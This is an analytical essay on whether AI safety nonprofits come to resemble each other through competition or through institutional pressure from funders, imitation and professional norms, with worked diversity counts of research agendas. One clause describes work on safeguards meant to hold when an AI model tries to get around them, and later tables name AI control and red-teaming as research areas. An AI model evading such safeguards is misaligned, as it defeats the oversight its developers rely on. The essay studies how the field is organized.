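# Competitive and Institutional Explanations of Why AI Safety Nonprofits Resemble Each Other

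## The two explanations and the organizations they are applied to

Organizations that do the same kind of work often come to resemble each other. Sociologists call this process isomorphism and explain it in two ways. The competitive explanation is that some practices perform better, and organizations without them either close or adopt them. The institutional explanation is that organizations answer to the same powerful outsiders, copy each other when unsure what to do, and hire people with the same training. These pressures can make organizations alike whether or not the shared practices perform better.

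AI safety nonprofits are charities that do research, policy work and training meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Several run much the same program, in which junior researchers spend two or three months on a project under an experienced mentor. Many study the same few topics and publish in the same places. They may do these things because the practices work, or because the practices look right to the people who fund, hire and judge them.

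The resemblance alone doesn't show whether fellowships of this kind spread because they train good researchers or because funders recognize the format. In the first case, a new organization would be sensible to start one. In the second, many organizations may be making the same bet, and a newcomer who copies them learns nothing about whether the bet is good.

### What the nonprofits do and who pays

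Some of these nonprofits do technical research. Redwood Research develops safeguards meant to work even when an AI model tries to get around them, and METR measures how well models carry out long tasks without human help. Others, like the Centre for the Governance of AI, study law and policy. MATS trains newcomers by pairing them with established researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups, was founded in 2000.

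AI safety nonprofits are one of several kinds of organization that work on AI safety. Companies that build AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also employ safety researchers, as do universities and government bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute. Together with the funders, these organizations form what sociologists call an organizational field, meaning all the organizations that make up a recognized area of activity, including those that fund, use or regulate the work.

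Philanthropy pays for most of the nonprofits' work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another large funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Smaller funds, wealthy individuals and some governments supply much of the rest.

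The field lacks customers in the ordinary sense. A firm that buys bad payroll software soon finds its staff unpaid, loses money, and changes supplier. If enough buyers do the same, the software maker goes out of business. Because the same firm pays for the software, uses it and suffers when it fails, it has both the knowledge and the motive to punish bad work.

Foundations pay for safety research, while AI developers, officials and other researchers use the results, usually for free. The research is supposed to protect the general public, most of whom never hear of it. If it is wrong, the foundation has wasted a grant, but others bear the larger loss, and the foundation may not learn of that loss for years. Much of the work aims to prevent accidents that have not happened yet, so until one does, a useless safeguard and a good one can have the same record. When a nonprofit sells services,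 such as testing a model under contract, the buyer may be the company that made the model, but that company is not the only one to suffer if the test misses something. Researchers do catch mistakes in each other's work, but nobody loses sales when they do.

### The competitive explanation

Amos Hawley, a sociologist who applied ideas from ecology to human communities, stated the basic principle in 1968: units that face the same environmental conditions take on a similar form. He also described a variant in which one key unit stands between the others and their environment. Because the others have to deal with it on standard terms, they develop similar internal arrangements. A dominant funder would be a natural candidate for this role, although Hawley was not writing about foundations.

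Michael Hannan and John Freeman built on Hawley in "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977). They studied populations, meaning sets of organizations that depend on their surroundings in the same way. They asked "why are there so many kinds of organizations?" (quoted in Haveman and David, *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, 2008) and answered that the variety of organizations follows the variety of environments. Where organizations all face the same demands, only the organizations that meet them will last, and they will look alike.

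They described two routes to that result. One is selection, in which organizations of the less suitable form close or shrink, while those of the better form grow and new founders start with it. The other is learning, a kind of adaptation in which decision makers work out which response suits their circumstances and change what their organizations do. For example, if mentored fellowships train researchers better than small unsupervised grants, then under selection the organizations that give unsupervised grants close or shrink, and those that run fellowships become more common. Under learning, the grant programs stay open, but a director who notices that former fellows do better work switches to fellowships.

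Hannan and Freeman focused mostly on selection because they doubted that organizations could change much. Haveman and David list eight sources of this inertia from Hannan and Freeman's work. Four are internal: money already sunk in equipment and specialized staff, the limited information that reaches decision makers, vested interests, and the organization's own history, which justifies past choices and keeps alternatives from being considered. For example, a nonprofit with six specialists in the inner workings of neural networks cannot easily become a policy institute within a year. The other four are external: barriers to entering or leaving an activity, limits on information about the outside world, the need to stay legitimate, and the possibility that a strategy that works for one organization may stop working once everyone follows it.

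The inertia argument is weaker for AI safety nonprofits than for steel mills, though. Haveman and David note that ecologists expect older and larger organizations to be more inert, and most safety nonprofits are young and small. Many could change their programs within a year. Researchers judging this field therefore have to examine why surviving organizations changed course, as well as count closures. Learning and copying are hardest to tell apart when explaining those changes.

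Hannan and Freeman pointed out that whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the level of analysis. When a foundation replaces one grantee with another, the population of nonprofits has gone through selection, while the foundation has adapted by learning, or at least by changing its mind.

### The institutional explanation

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell were both new to Yale in 1979. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts how Powell used to watch brightly dressed students change into white shirts and navy jackets in the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms. The jackets did not make them better analysts, but the students believed they would not be taken seriously without them. They were seeking legitimacy, which means being seen as proper and credible by the standards of people whose support one needs.

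In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) reversed Hannan and Freeman's question by asking, "What makes organizations so similar?" They thought competition could explain similarity in fields where it was free and open, but that in much of modern life the state and the professions had replaced the marketplace as the force behind similarity. They named three pressures that make organizations alike.

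Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on and from the expectations of the wider society. It includes law but can be quite informal. One of their examples was urban neighborhood groups, many of them committed to participatory democracy, which built hierarchies to win support from hierarchical donor organizations. This can happen without an order from any donor, as long as the group can guess what a donor will find easy to deal with.

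Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others under uncertainty. When people poorly understand how their methods produce results, or their goals are unclear, they can avoid a difficult search for solutions by modeling their organization on one that seems successful. DiMaggio and Powell described a large public television station that reorganized into divisions, as business corporations do. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some services were now duplicated. But they believed the change would show the companies they dealt with that the station was becoming more businesslike.

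Normative pressure works through professions. People with the same training and professional networks tend to see the same problems and regard the same solutions as obvious. DiMaggio and Powell cited research on Wisconsin school superintendents whose careers had been so similar that their backgrounds and outlook no longer predicted who would advance further.

DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that these pressures, though distinct in theory, overlap in practice. Harrison's account of the New York television station WNET shows this overlap. The Reagan administration had cut the public money on which the station relied, so it had reason to avoid offending critics in Washington, which is coercive pressure. Consultants, who in DiMaggio and Powell's view carry a small stock of organizational models from client to client, then recommended a more top-down structure. It is therefore hard to attribute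 WNET's reorganization to a single pressure.

DiMaggio and Powell held that all three processes can be expected to proceed without evidence that they make an organization more efficient internally, but they did not hold that the adopted practices are useless. An organization that looks familiar can more easily recruit ambitious staff, deal with partners and fit the categories that grantmakers use. These benefits come from being similar to other organizations, and would exist even if the practice did nothing for the work itself. Conformity may also be shallow, since Meyer and Rowan had already argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations can adopt an approved structure while keeping it separate from their daily activities.

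### Where the two explanations overlap

The competitive and institutional explanations differ in what gets rewarded or imitated, which is performance in the first and legitimacy in the second. Either can involve selection or adaptation. A funder can withhold money from organizations that look odd, which is selection on legitimacy, and a director can switch to a better method after studying results, which is adaptation to performance. Knowing how a change spread through the population therefore doesn't settle which explanation applies.

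Ecologists also gave legitimacy a role. In the model that Haveman and David call density dependence, the first few organizations of a new type struggle partly because the type is unfamiliar. As more appear, it becomes familiar, so foundings rise and failures fall. Once the population is large, new organizations mostly add competition for the same resources, so foundings fall and failures rise. Hannan and Freeman found this pattern in American labor unions, which do not support themselves by selling a product. Populations of organizations can therefore go through something like selection without an ordinary market, and a wave of closures among safety nonprofits would not prove that the best research survived.

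Forty years after the original article, Powell (2023) gave a lecture with the same title, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, that reduced the argument to 75 words about when each explanation should apply. If competition is fierce and selection on performance is intense, organizations in the same niche become similar for Hannan and Freeman's reasons. If not, they may still become similar if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three conditions holds: they are subject to common formal or informal regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professional projects or certification are at work in them.

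In 1983, Scott and John Meyer drew a similar distinction between technical and institutional environments, which Scott describes in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (1987). In a technical environment, organizations exchange a product or service in a market that rewards "effective and efficient control of the work process." In an institutional environment, they must conform to rules and requirements to gain support and legitimacy.

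Scott's wording puts safety nonprofits on the institutional side almost by definition, because their research is not for sale. Powell's wording leaves the question more open, because his condition is intense selection on performance, and a market is only one way to get that. Nonprofits compete hard for grants, and a funder with excellent judgement could in principle weed out weak research more strictly than many markets weed out weak products. Whether AI safety nonprofits meet Powell's condition therefore depends on how well funders can judge their work.

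### Why safety nonprofits seem to fit the institutional account

DiMaggio and Powell turned their argument into twelve hypotheses. Those marked A concern a single organization, and those marked B concern a whole field. Five of the twelve apply directly to safety nonprofits.

| Hypothesis | Condition | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-1 | An organization depends heavily on another | It comes to resemble the one it depends on, in structure, climate and focus |
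| A-2 | Its resources come from few sources | It changes to resemble those sources |
| B-1 | A whole field relies on one source of support, or on several similar ones | Organizations across the field are more alike |
| A-3 | The link between means and ends is uncertain | The organization models itself on others that it thinks are successful |
| A-4 | Its goals are ambiguous | It does the same |

They gave two reasons for A-4. An organization that cannot point to clear results depends more on appearances. Its members may also prefer copying another organization's design to openly discussing their own organization's purpose, since that discussion could divide them.

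Safety nonprofits appear to meet all of these conditions. Many get a large part of their budget from one foundation, and the next-largest funders share much of its outlook. Nobody yet knows how much a given line of research, such as studying a model's internal workings, lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The goal is also vague. "Making AI safe" can mean building better safeguards, slowing development or preparing governments, and people in the field disagree about which matters most. Two further hypotheses, A-5 and A-6, link similarity to hiring by academic credentials and to managers' activity in professional associations. Staff in the field often come through the same degrees and fellowships, although it has no license or professional body in the strict sense.

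A-1 and A-2 fit less well than they first appear to, because they are about resembling the funder, and a twenty-person research group is not structured much like a foundation. It may well share the foundation's priorities and style of reasoning. But many founders and grantmakers in AI safety came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and they held similar views before the founders depended on the grantmakers for money. Powell's own list of criticisms includes the remark that coercive isomorphism sounds like "resource dependence," the simpler theory that organizations bend to whoever controls what they need. A group that changes its agenda because its main funder asked it to is certainly under pressure, but the change may still be an improvement.

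The evidence for both explanations comes from other fields. Powell traces the original argument to research on publishers, public television, nonprofit arts organizations and community groups. The ecological studies that Haveman and David review cover unions, breweries, newspapers, credit unions and day-care centers, among others. Applying either explanation to AI safety nonprofits extends it beyond the fields studied, and none of these findings establishes what happened among those nonprofits.

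Even a perfect fit would show only that the institutional explanation is plausible. DiMaggio and Powell phrased their hypotheses as comparisons, such as that greater dependence leads to greater similarity. Testing them requires organizations that differ in dependence, or a period in which dependence changed. A field in which every condition is high at once provides no such contrast. Similarity under these conditions could also have other causes. A single funder could produce similar grantees by consistently picking good work. A new generation of AI models could lead a dozen groups to work on the same problem in the same month without any of them looking at what the others were doing.

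The television station is stronger evidence than a list of matching conditions because its executives' reasons are on record. They doubted that the new structure was more efficient and adopted it for what it would signal. The comparable evidence for a safety nonprofit would be what its directors knew about a practice when they adopted it and what they expected to gain from it.

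## What "works" means when funders decide who survives

The competitive explanation is that practices spread because they work. When the director of a safety nonprofit says that her fellowship program works, she might mean that former fellows do good research or that funders keep paying for it. Whether anyone can test the explanation depends on which meaning of "works" it uses.

### Two meanings of "works"

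Technical performance is how well a practice achieves its intended research or safety result, and funder approval is how well it attracts grants. For a fellowship, technical performance might be how much better former fellows do research than similar applicants who did not get a place. For a test of whether an AI model is dangerous, it might be how well the test predicts the model's behavior after public release. Nobody can observe how much a single practice makes AI safer, so that can't serve as the measure.

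Suppose a foundation funds fellowships generously because a list of twenty named fellows is easy to show to its board, while nonprofits that give unsupervised grants run out of money. If "works" means "wins grants", fellowships spread because they worked, and the competitive explanation is correct. It would be just as correct if the foundation chose nonprofits by the color of their letterhead. Any practice that funders reward would count as one that works, so no observation could count against the explanation. The institutional explanation would also become part of the competitive one, because looking proper to funders would be a way of performing well.

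Haveman and David note that ecologists attribute an organization's survival to tangible flows of resources, while institutionalists attribute it to the subjective assessments of the people around it. These explanations are hard to separate in a field that depends on grants, because grantmakers fund organizations they think well of. A record of who received money doesn't show what those opinions were based on.

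The two meanings can even conflict. *Institutional Theories of Organization* (Zucker, 1987) describes a version of institutional theory in which conforming to outside expectations brings an organization more resources and better chances of survival but makes it less efficient. A research group that spends two months a year on polished reports might be an example. Conversely, a team that repeats other groups' experiments might find serious errors and still struggle to raise money, because it would seldom have anything new to announce. The two explanations disagree in cases like these, but both can account for a practice that improves the research and also pleases funders.

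The institutional explanation can also be made true by definition. Zucker criticizes earlier work that used persistence both to define an institutionalized practice and to detect one. The term "legitimacy" can lead to the same mistake. If it includes a reputation for accurate results, then a funder who pays for accuracy is paying for legitimacy, and the competitive explanation becomes part of the institutional one. A workable rule is to count a reputation as technical performance if it would collapse when results turned bad, and as legitimacy if it would survive.

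Fundraising pays for research, which makes it a little harder to separate fundraising success from technical performance. If a familiar format brings in enough money to hire five more researchers, the nonprofit will do more research. But another nonprofit might have done as much or more with the same money, so it is best to judge technical performance relative to budget.

### Technical and institutional environments

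Scott and Meyer distinguished technical environments, which reward efficient work, from institutional environments, which reward conformity to rules. Scott (1990), in *Changes in Organizations and in Organizational Research*, adds that technical environments exert control through pressure on output, while institutional environments regulate how people do the work and who may do it. He treats the two as separate scales, so an organization can face both kinds of demand or neither. He then divides each scale into strong and weak, which he admits is arbitrary, to make a grid with four cells.

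| | Strong institutional demands | Weak institutional demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong technical demands | General hospital | Chip maker |
| Weak technical demands | School, AI safety nonprofit | Health club |

The hospital, the school and the health club are Scott's own examples, and the chip maker belongs in the category where he put most manufacturing. A computer company can measure a chip's speed and fault rate before ordering a million of them. Regulators monitor the factory's safety and pollution but mostly leave the chip's design alone. A hospital must both treat its patients effectively and satisfy outside bodies. Zucker mentions that unaccredited hospitals are unlikely to attract top physicians and cannot receive state funds. Schools need certified teachers and an approved curriculum, but they rarely close for teaching their pupils too little.

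The safety nonprofit is the hardest to place. Its technical demands are weak in Scott's sense, because no market tests its output. Its institutional demands are strong only informally, since AI safety researchers need no license and the expectations come from a few funders and a small professional community. In its early years the field may have been closer to the health club. Scott thought organizations with neither kind of support tend to be small and unstable, and gave American child care as an example. In many European countries, clear regulations and dependable funding had made child care stable. Large funders may have done something similar for AI safety.

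Safety nonprofits also differ in how easily others can test their work. A developer can run a testing tool and see whether it finds the faults it should, but nobody can do that with a proposal for a treaty that governments might sign in ten years. A nonprofit that builds testing tools therefore faces stronger technical demands than one that drafts treaty proposals, even if the same foundation funds both.

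Scott links each environment to its own idea of rationality. In a technical environment, it means choosing methods that reliably produce the intended outcome. In an institutional one, it means being able to explain past actions in a way others find understandable and acceptable. A grant report can show either kind. One nonprofit might report that another team used its method to catch 40 of 50 planted faults. A second nonprofit might list three new hires with doctorates, a workshop and four papers. Both could win a renewal, but only the first report gives the funder much evidence of technical performance.

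### Whether expert funders can replace a market

A defender of the competitive explanation can accept all of this and still argue that funders do what customers do elsewhere. Expert grantmakers can read the papers, ask rival teams for a frank opinion and compare dozens of projects. Many customers, such as patients choosing a surgeon, know far less about what they buy. A foundation that wants to reduce the risks of AI also has a reason to care whether the work is good. If its staff judge well, funder approval will track technical performance, and the nonprofits that do better research will survive. They would then belong in the same cell of the grid as the hospital, and would meet Powell's condition of intense selection on performance even though they sell nothing.

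Renewal decisions could select for quality even if grantmakers were not especially accurate. In a hypothetical group of 100 projects, half of them good, suppose grantmakers keep a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4 at each renewal. After three renewals, about 11 good projects and 3 bad ones remain, so the share of good ones has risen from 50 to 77 percent. The process is still wasteful, since about 39 good projects have lost their funding.

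Later renewals raise the share of good projects only if each one is a fresh judgement. If the same features mislead grantmakers every time, such as a confident style or a famous adviser, later renewals remove no more projects, and the share stays at 60 percent, where the first renewal left it.

Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, sets out what competition needs in order to make organizations converge on an efficient design. Either selection has to operate effectively, or decision makers have to be able to identify the better design and install it despite resistance. For safety funders, this comes down to several demanding conditions:

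- Grantmakers learn something about the quality of the work that does not come from the organization's reputation or format.
- They learn it in time to affect a renewal, even when the work aims to prevent an accident that may be years away.
- They act on it, which includes cutting respected groups and expanding odd ones.
- Their mistakes do not all run the same way. If several foundations rely on each other's advice, a good nonprofit that one of them wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to go.

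Even if all this holds, grantmakers mostly choose among organizations, and each organization combines many practices. A team of excellent researchers could deserve every grant it wins while running a fellowship that teaches its fellows nothing. The fellowship would survive along with the team, and newcomers might copy it. Funders' good judgement would explain why the team lasted, but it would not show that fellowships work.

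The success of funded groups cannot show that funders judge well, because funding is a large part of what makes a group succeed. That would require a measure of quality that does not depend on the funders' own opinion, such as whether other teams can reproduce the results. Evidence that funders regularly drop prestigious grantees after poor work would also support the claim. Funders may well be good at judging software, which anyone can run, but not long-range strategy, where they have little to check.

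### Six processes that could produce the same resemblance

"Competitive" and "institutional" are broad labels, and neither describes a single process. At least six could lead many nonprofits to run similar fellowships:

- Selection on performance: nonprofits whose programs train people badly shrink or close, while those with better programs grow.
- Learning from performance: directors notice that mentored fellows do better research, and switch to that format.
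- Funder pressure: directors start fellowships because the foundation they depend on asks for them, or seems to like them.
- Imitation: directors who are unsure how to train researchers copy a nonprofit they admire. This includes information cascades, in which each director sensibly follows earlier choices and ignores private evidence.
- Professional norms: staff who were once fellows themselves regard a fellowship as the normal way into the field.
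- Common cause: a new generation of AI models creates a sudden need for researchers, and several nonprofits respond to it in the same way.

Selection and learning belong to the competitive explanation, as long as "performance" means technical performance. The institutional explanation covers funder pressure (the coercive route), imitation (the mimetic route) and professional norms (the normative route). Common cause is not part of either explanation.

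A foundation might push its grantees toward a practice because good evidence supports it, and stop pushing when the evidence changes. Through this pressure, the foundation would pass on what it had learned to its grantees.

Evidence that something outside the organizations changed their behavior doesn't show what kind of influence it was. Schneiberg and Clemens, in *The Typical Tools for the Job*, describe research on countries that adopted international standards for reporting education data. Until the Second World War, 10 to 15 percent of countries adopted them per decade. Then the rate jumped, and soon nearly every country had adopted them. Researchers took such jumps as a sign of worldwide institutional influence. Schneiberg and Clemens object that such studies too often treat any outside influence as proof of a cultural one. If a dozen safety nonprofits took up the same topic within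 six months, the cause could be a new grant program, a fashionable paper or a new model.

The six processes differ more in what happens around the adoption than in the resemblance they leave behind.

| Process | First adopters | Response to bad results | Depth of use | Response to a change of funder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection on performance | No particular group; the practice spreads as its users grow | Users may keep it, but they shrink or close | Full, since adoption on paper brings no advantage | Little, if the new funder also rewards good work |
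| Learning from performance | Those with the problem it solves | They change it or drop it | Full, with adjustments to local needs | Little |
| Funder pressure | Those most dependent on the funder | They keep it while the funder wants it | As deep as the funder checks | They drop it if the new funder does not want it |
| Imitation | Those unsure what to do who know an admired user | They keep it while admired organizations do | Visible features first, sometimes nothing more | Little, unless the new funder changes whom they admire |
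| Professional norms | Those whose staff share the relevant training | They keep it and blame the execution | Full and sincere | Little until the staff change |
| Common cause | Those the shared circumstance reaches first, often many at once | Each responds in its own way | Full, but with different details | Little while the circumstance lasts |

These are tendencies, and several processes can affect one practice. Haveman and David report that the first organizations to adopt a new structure tend to have control or coordination problems that they hope it will solve. Later adopters increasingly copy it because it has become the accepted way to do things. Early users of a fellowship format could therefore have adopted it through learning, and later users through imitation. If so, we could infer little about the later users from evidence about the early ones.

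Organizations can also react to their own bad results and to each other at the same time. In another of Haveman and David's examples, poor performance led Japanese firms to abandon their guarantees of permanent employment, and they did so faster as more firms cut staff. Beckert suggests why a copied practice may outlast bad results: a decision maker who did what others would have done has some protection from blame.

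Shallow use of a practice is a useful warning sign that an organization adopted it to satisfy outsiders. The textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?* describes American corporations that came under moral pressure, from the 1970s to the 1990s, to tie executives' long-term pay to shareholders' interests. Some announced such plans but never put them into effect, which sociologists call decoupling. But Zucker lists lack of commitment as a competing interpretation, and a small nonprofit may lack the staff to carry out what it announced.

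Deep use of a practice doesn't establish performance as the explanation either. Zucker reviews DiMaggio and Powell's study of 111 art museums, which found that institutional pressures reached the museums' core work, affecting how they divided staff and money between administrative and artistic work.

A change of funder is most useful for detecting funder pressure, provided the old and new funders want different things. If a practice disappears soon after the foundation that favored it leaves, and there is no new evidence about the practice's results, learning is a poor explanation. If the practice stays, funder pressure becomes less likely, but imitation, norms and learning remain possible.

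### How much an observation should count

Few observations fit one explanation and flatly contradict the other. What matters is how much more probable an observation is under one than under the other. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a nonprofit runs a fair comparison, finds that its fellows do no better research than similar applicants it turned away, and continues the program unchanged. Say the probability of this is 0.6 if the institutional explanation is true and 0.2 if the competitive one is. These numbers, like all those below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for safety nonprofits. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. Someone who began with even odds should now favor the institutional explanation by 3 to 1, a probability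 of 75 percent. Someone who began at 4 to 1 for the competitive explanation should still favor it, but only by 4 to 3.

The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 can be averages over the separate processes. On the institutional side, suppose the program would continue with probability 0.5 under funder pressure, 0.5 under imitation and 0.8 under professional norms. If the three are equally plausible, the average is 0.6. On the competitive side, suppose the probability is 0.1 under learning and 0.3 under selection, which average 0.2. Selection gets the higher figure because a failing organization can keep its program and lose its funding later.

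By the same rule, if the nonprofit had dropped the program, the probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.8, and even odds would become 2 to 1 for the competitive explanation. If persistence counts as evidence for one explanation, abandonment has to count as evidence for the other.

Similarity alone gives little or no reason to prefer either explanation if it is about equally likely under both. If its probability is 0.9 under each, the likelihood ratio is 1 and even odds stay even. Beckert argues that competition, power and imitation can each produce variety as well as convergence, which is a reason not to assume that similarity favors either explanation. For example, nonprofits that compete for grants may look for a niche that nobody else fills, and a powerful foundation may want its grantees to try different things.

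The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how convincing the bad result was. If the comparison had covered only eight fellows, a director who cared only about performance might reasonably have carried on. The probability of carrying on under the competitive explanation might then be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to 1.2.

The 3 to 1 ratio also compares only two explanations. If a common cause, such as an urgent shortage of researchers, would keep the program going with probability 0.6, the observation doesn't favor the institutional explanation over it.

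The odds from separate cases can be multiplied together only if the cases are independent under each explanation. If five nonprofits each continued a program after a bad result, and each decision counts as 3 to 1 evidence, multiplying gives odds of 243 to 1. But if all five depend on one foundation, and it told them to continue, they provide little more evidence than a single case.

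## Checking whether safety nonprofits have become more alike

Convergence is a fall in variety over time, so checking for it requires comparing nonprofits on at least two dates. Many safety nonprofits run similar fellowships, but this alone doesn't show that they have become more alike. If ten nonprofits all opened with a fellowship and still run one, they are alike without having converged, and we would need to explain why they started out alike.

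### How to measure variety

The first step is to choose one trait, such as research agenda, program format, legal form or publication habits. Each trait needs its own count because nonprofits can become more alike in one and less alike in another. For example, twenty nonprofits might all adopt the three-month fellowship while their fellows study a growing range of topics.

The next step is to decide which organizations to count, and at which dates. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers together and found that over 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. A count that included ethics groups only at the later date could show a rise in variety even if no group had changed.

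Researchers also define safety differently. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg's study had classed as safety, only 27 percent fell in Silva's safety category, largely because Silva excluded general work on reliability. Either definition is reasonable, but a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout. It also has to include organizations that have since closed, or its early counts will include only those that survived.

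The last step is the measurement. A convenient measure is the effective number of types:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each type)

Suppose ten nonprofits train newcomers. In 2020, four run fellowships, three run courses, two give grants and one offers residencies. The squared shares are 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of program types is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. By 2025, eight run fellowships, one runs courses and one gives grants. The sum is now 0.66 and the effective number about 1.5. Counting the types would show a fall from four to three and miss most of the change.

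The effective number equals the number of types when all are equally common, and falls to 1 when every organization is the same type. It does not depend on which type is most common. If eight of the ten organizations had run courses in 2020, one a fellowship and one a grant program, the effective number would have been 1.5 at both dates. Most of the organizations would have changed their program without becoming more alike.

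### Comparing older and newer groups

A public list from September 2025 records the founding year and one research category for each of 70 technical AI safety groups. The categories include interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

| Category | Founded before 2021 | Founded since |
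| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 7 | 10 |
| Language model safety | 4 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 3 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 10 |
| AI security | 0 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 3 |
| AI control, interdisciplinary, multi-agent | 0 | 2 each |
| Seven other categories | 0 | 1 each |
| Total groups | 16 | 54 |
| Effective number of categories | 3.3 | 7.7 |

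For the older groups, the squared counts add up to 49 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 78, and 16² / 78 is about 3.3. For the newer groups, 54² / 378 is about 7.7. On these figures, the newer groups are more than twice as varied, which is the opposite of what convergence would produce. The figures are fragile, but they are a reason not to assume that the field has converged.

Unequal sample sizes are a small part of the problem. Sixteen groups are less likely than 54 to fill many categories, and the basic formula makes small samples look too uniform because it allows for picking the same group twice. Using the chance that two different groups share a category corrects the formula. That chance is 26 percent for the older groups and 11 percent for the newer ones. Dividing 1 by each gives 3.9 and 8.8, so the gap remains after the correction.

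The choice of labels affects the result much more. Seven of the 16 older groups are labelled "miscellaneous", so Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute count as the same type. If each miscellaneous group counts as its own type, the corrected figures for older and newer groups are almost equal. The list also divides recent work more finely, with separate labels for interpretability, security, evaluations, control and the monitoring of models' written reasoning, although most of this work concerns language models. If these categories are merged with language model safety, the combined category holds 32 of the 54 newer groups, and the newer groups are less varied than the older ones.

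| Labels used | Older, basic | Newer, basic | Older, corrected | Newer, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in the list | 3.3 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Each miscellaneous group separate | 7.1 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Language model categories merged | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Observers who see the field as uniform may be thinking of the bottom row, since most new groups study the same kind of system. The groups do different things with that system, as the top row shows.

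The list doesn't show how each group's work changed over time, though, because it gives each group a single category, whatever it worked on earlier. It puts OpenAI under language model safety with a founding year of 2016, before OpenAI had built a large language model. If several older groups had moved to the same topic in 2022, the list would show that they shared a topic but not that their work had once been less alike.

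The list also has ordinary errors. It includes Apart Research twice (removing the duplicate raises the 7.7 figure to 7.8), and a reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

A companion list covers 45 organizations in policy, governance and advocacy. The effective number of categories is 2.4 for the 19 founded before 2021 and 3.7 for the 26 founded since, partly because the number of advocacy groups rises from two to seven. Finer labels are less of a concern here, because the figure for newer organizations is still 3.0 when the three that each have their own category are counted under research and advocacy. This is slightly better evidence that newer organizations are more varied, although the samples are small and the list again mixes nonprofits with companies and government offices.

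### What a count of nonprofits would need

The technical list includes nonprofits, university groups, government bodies, a couple of individual researchers, and companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire. Only a handful of the 16 older groups were independent nonprofits, too few for a comparison.

A proper count would include every safety nonprofit active in, say, 2021 and 2026, including projects that operate under another charity's legal status. It would use what each nonprofit published in the year being studied, since a current website describes current work. Two people would then independently sort the agendas using the same labels for both years, without knowing which year each agenda came from. If they often disagreed, the labels would be too vague to establish a trend.

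Some of the data for this check already exists. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 safety papers. They added preprints from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. They used the collection to compare safety with ethics and made the data public, so someone could pick out the nonprofits' papers and sort them by year.

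A study would need to split papers among organizations when their authors come from more than one. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gave each institution a share proportional to its number of authors. If two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper.

### What counts of research output show

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) maps current work in much more detail. The reviewers searched preprints, forum posts and a year of Twitter, mostly for work from between 30 November 2024 and 30 November 2025. They sorted about 800 links into some 70 research agendas, spending about two hours on each. Language models did some of the first sorting, and people then checked and reclassified the results. The review leaves out policy and most work on misuse. The table adds up the outputs under each of the review's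 main headings, excluding its separate lists of company papers.

| Heading | Agendas | Outputs | Largest agenda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box safety (shaping or supervising behavior, mostly without studying a model's insides) | 25 | 222 | AI control (22) |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 14 | 202 | Sparse coding, which splits a model's internal activity into simpler parts (44) |
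| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Red-teaming, or attacking models to find faults (57) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Agent foundations and two others (10 each) |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | Alternatives to aligning a single agent (13) |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 5 | 25 | AI supervision of AI that is improving (8) |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | Brain-like AI (6) |

For the same outputs, the effective number is about 4.5 across the seven headings and about 42 across all 74 agendas. Either number could be the baseline for a trend, but only when compared with another year whose outputs are sorted in the same way.

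The 2025 edition, the latest as of early December 2026, cannot be compared directly with the previous one because it categorizes work differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) organized work largely by aim, under headings such as "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing." The 2025 edition divided work mainly by whether it looks inside the model, and it moved evaluations from a subsection to their own heading. The number of links also rose from about 300 to about 800, which Arb Research explained by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." The 2025 edition lists agendas, which can each span several organizations, so even a consistent series would not show directly whether organizations had become more alike.

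Silva applied one set of labels to safety papers from several years. The number of these papers at the ten conferences grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Over the same period, the share on interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent, and the share on agent foundations fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent. The combined share of three groups, which cover attacks and defenses, alignment training, and safeguards and evaluations, rose from 18 to 60 percent. Because these figures don't give the full split across Silva's seven broad groups for each year, the effective number of groups can only be calculated as a range. It was between 2.6 and 2.8 in 2020 and between 3.1 and 4.4 in 2025, so variety rose.

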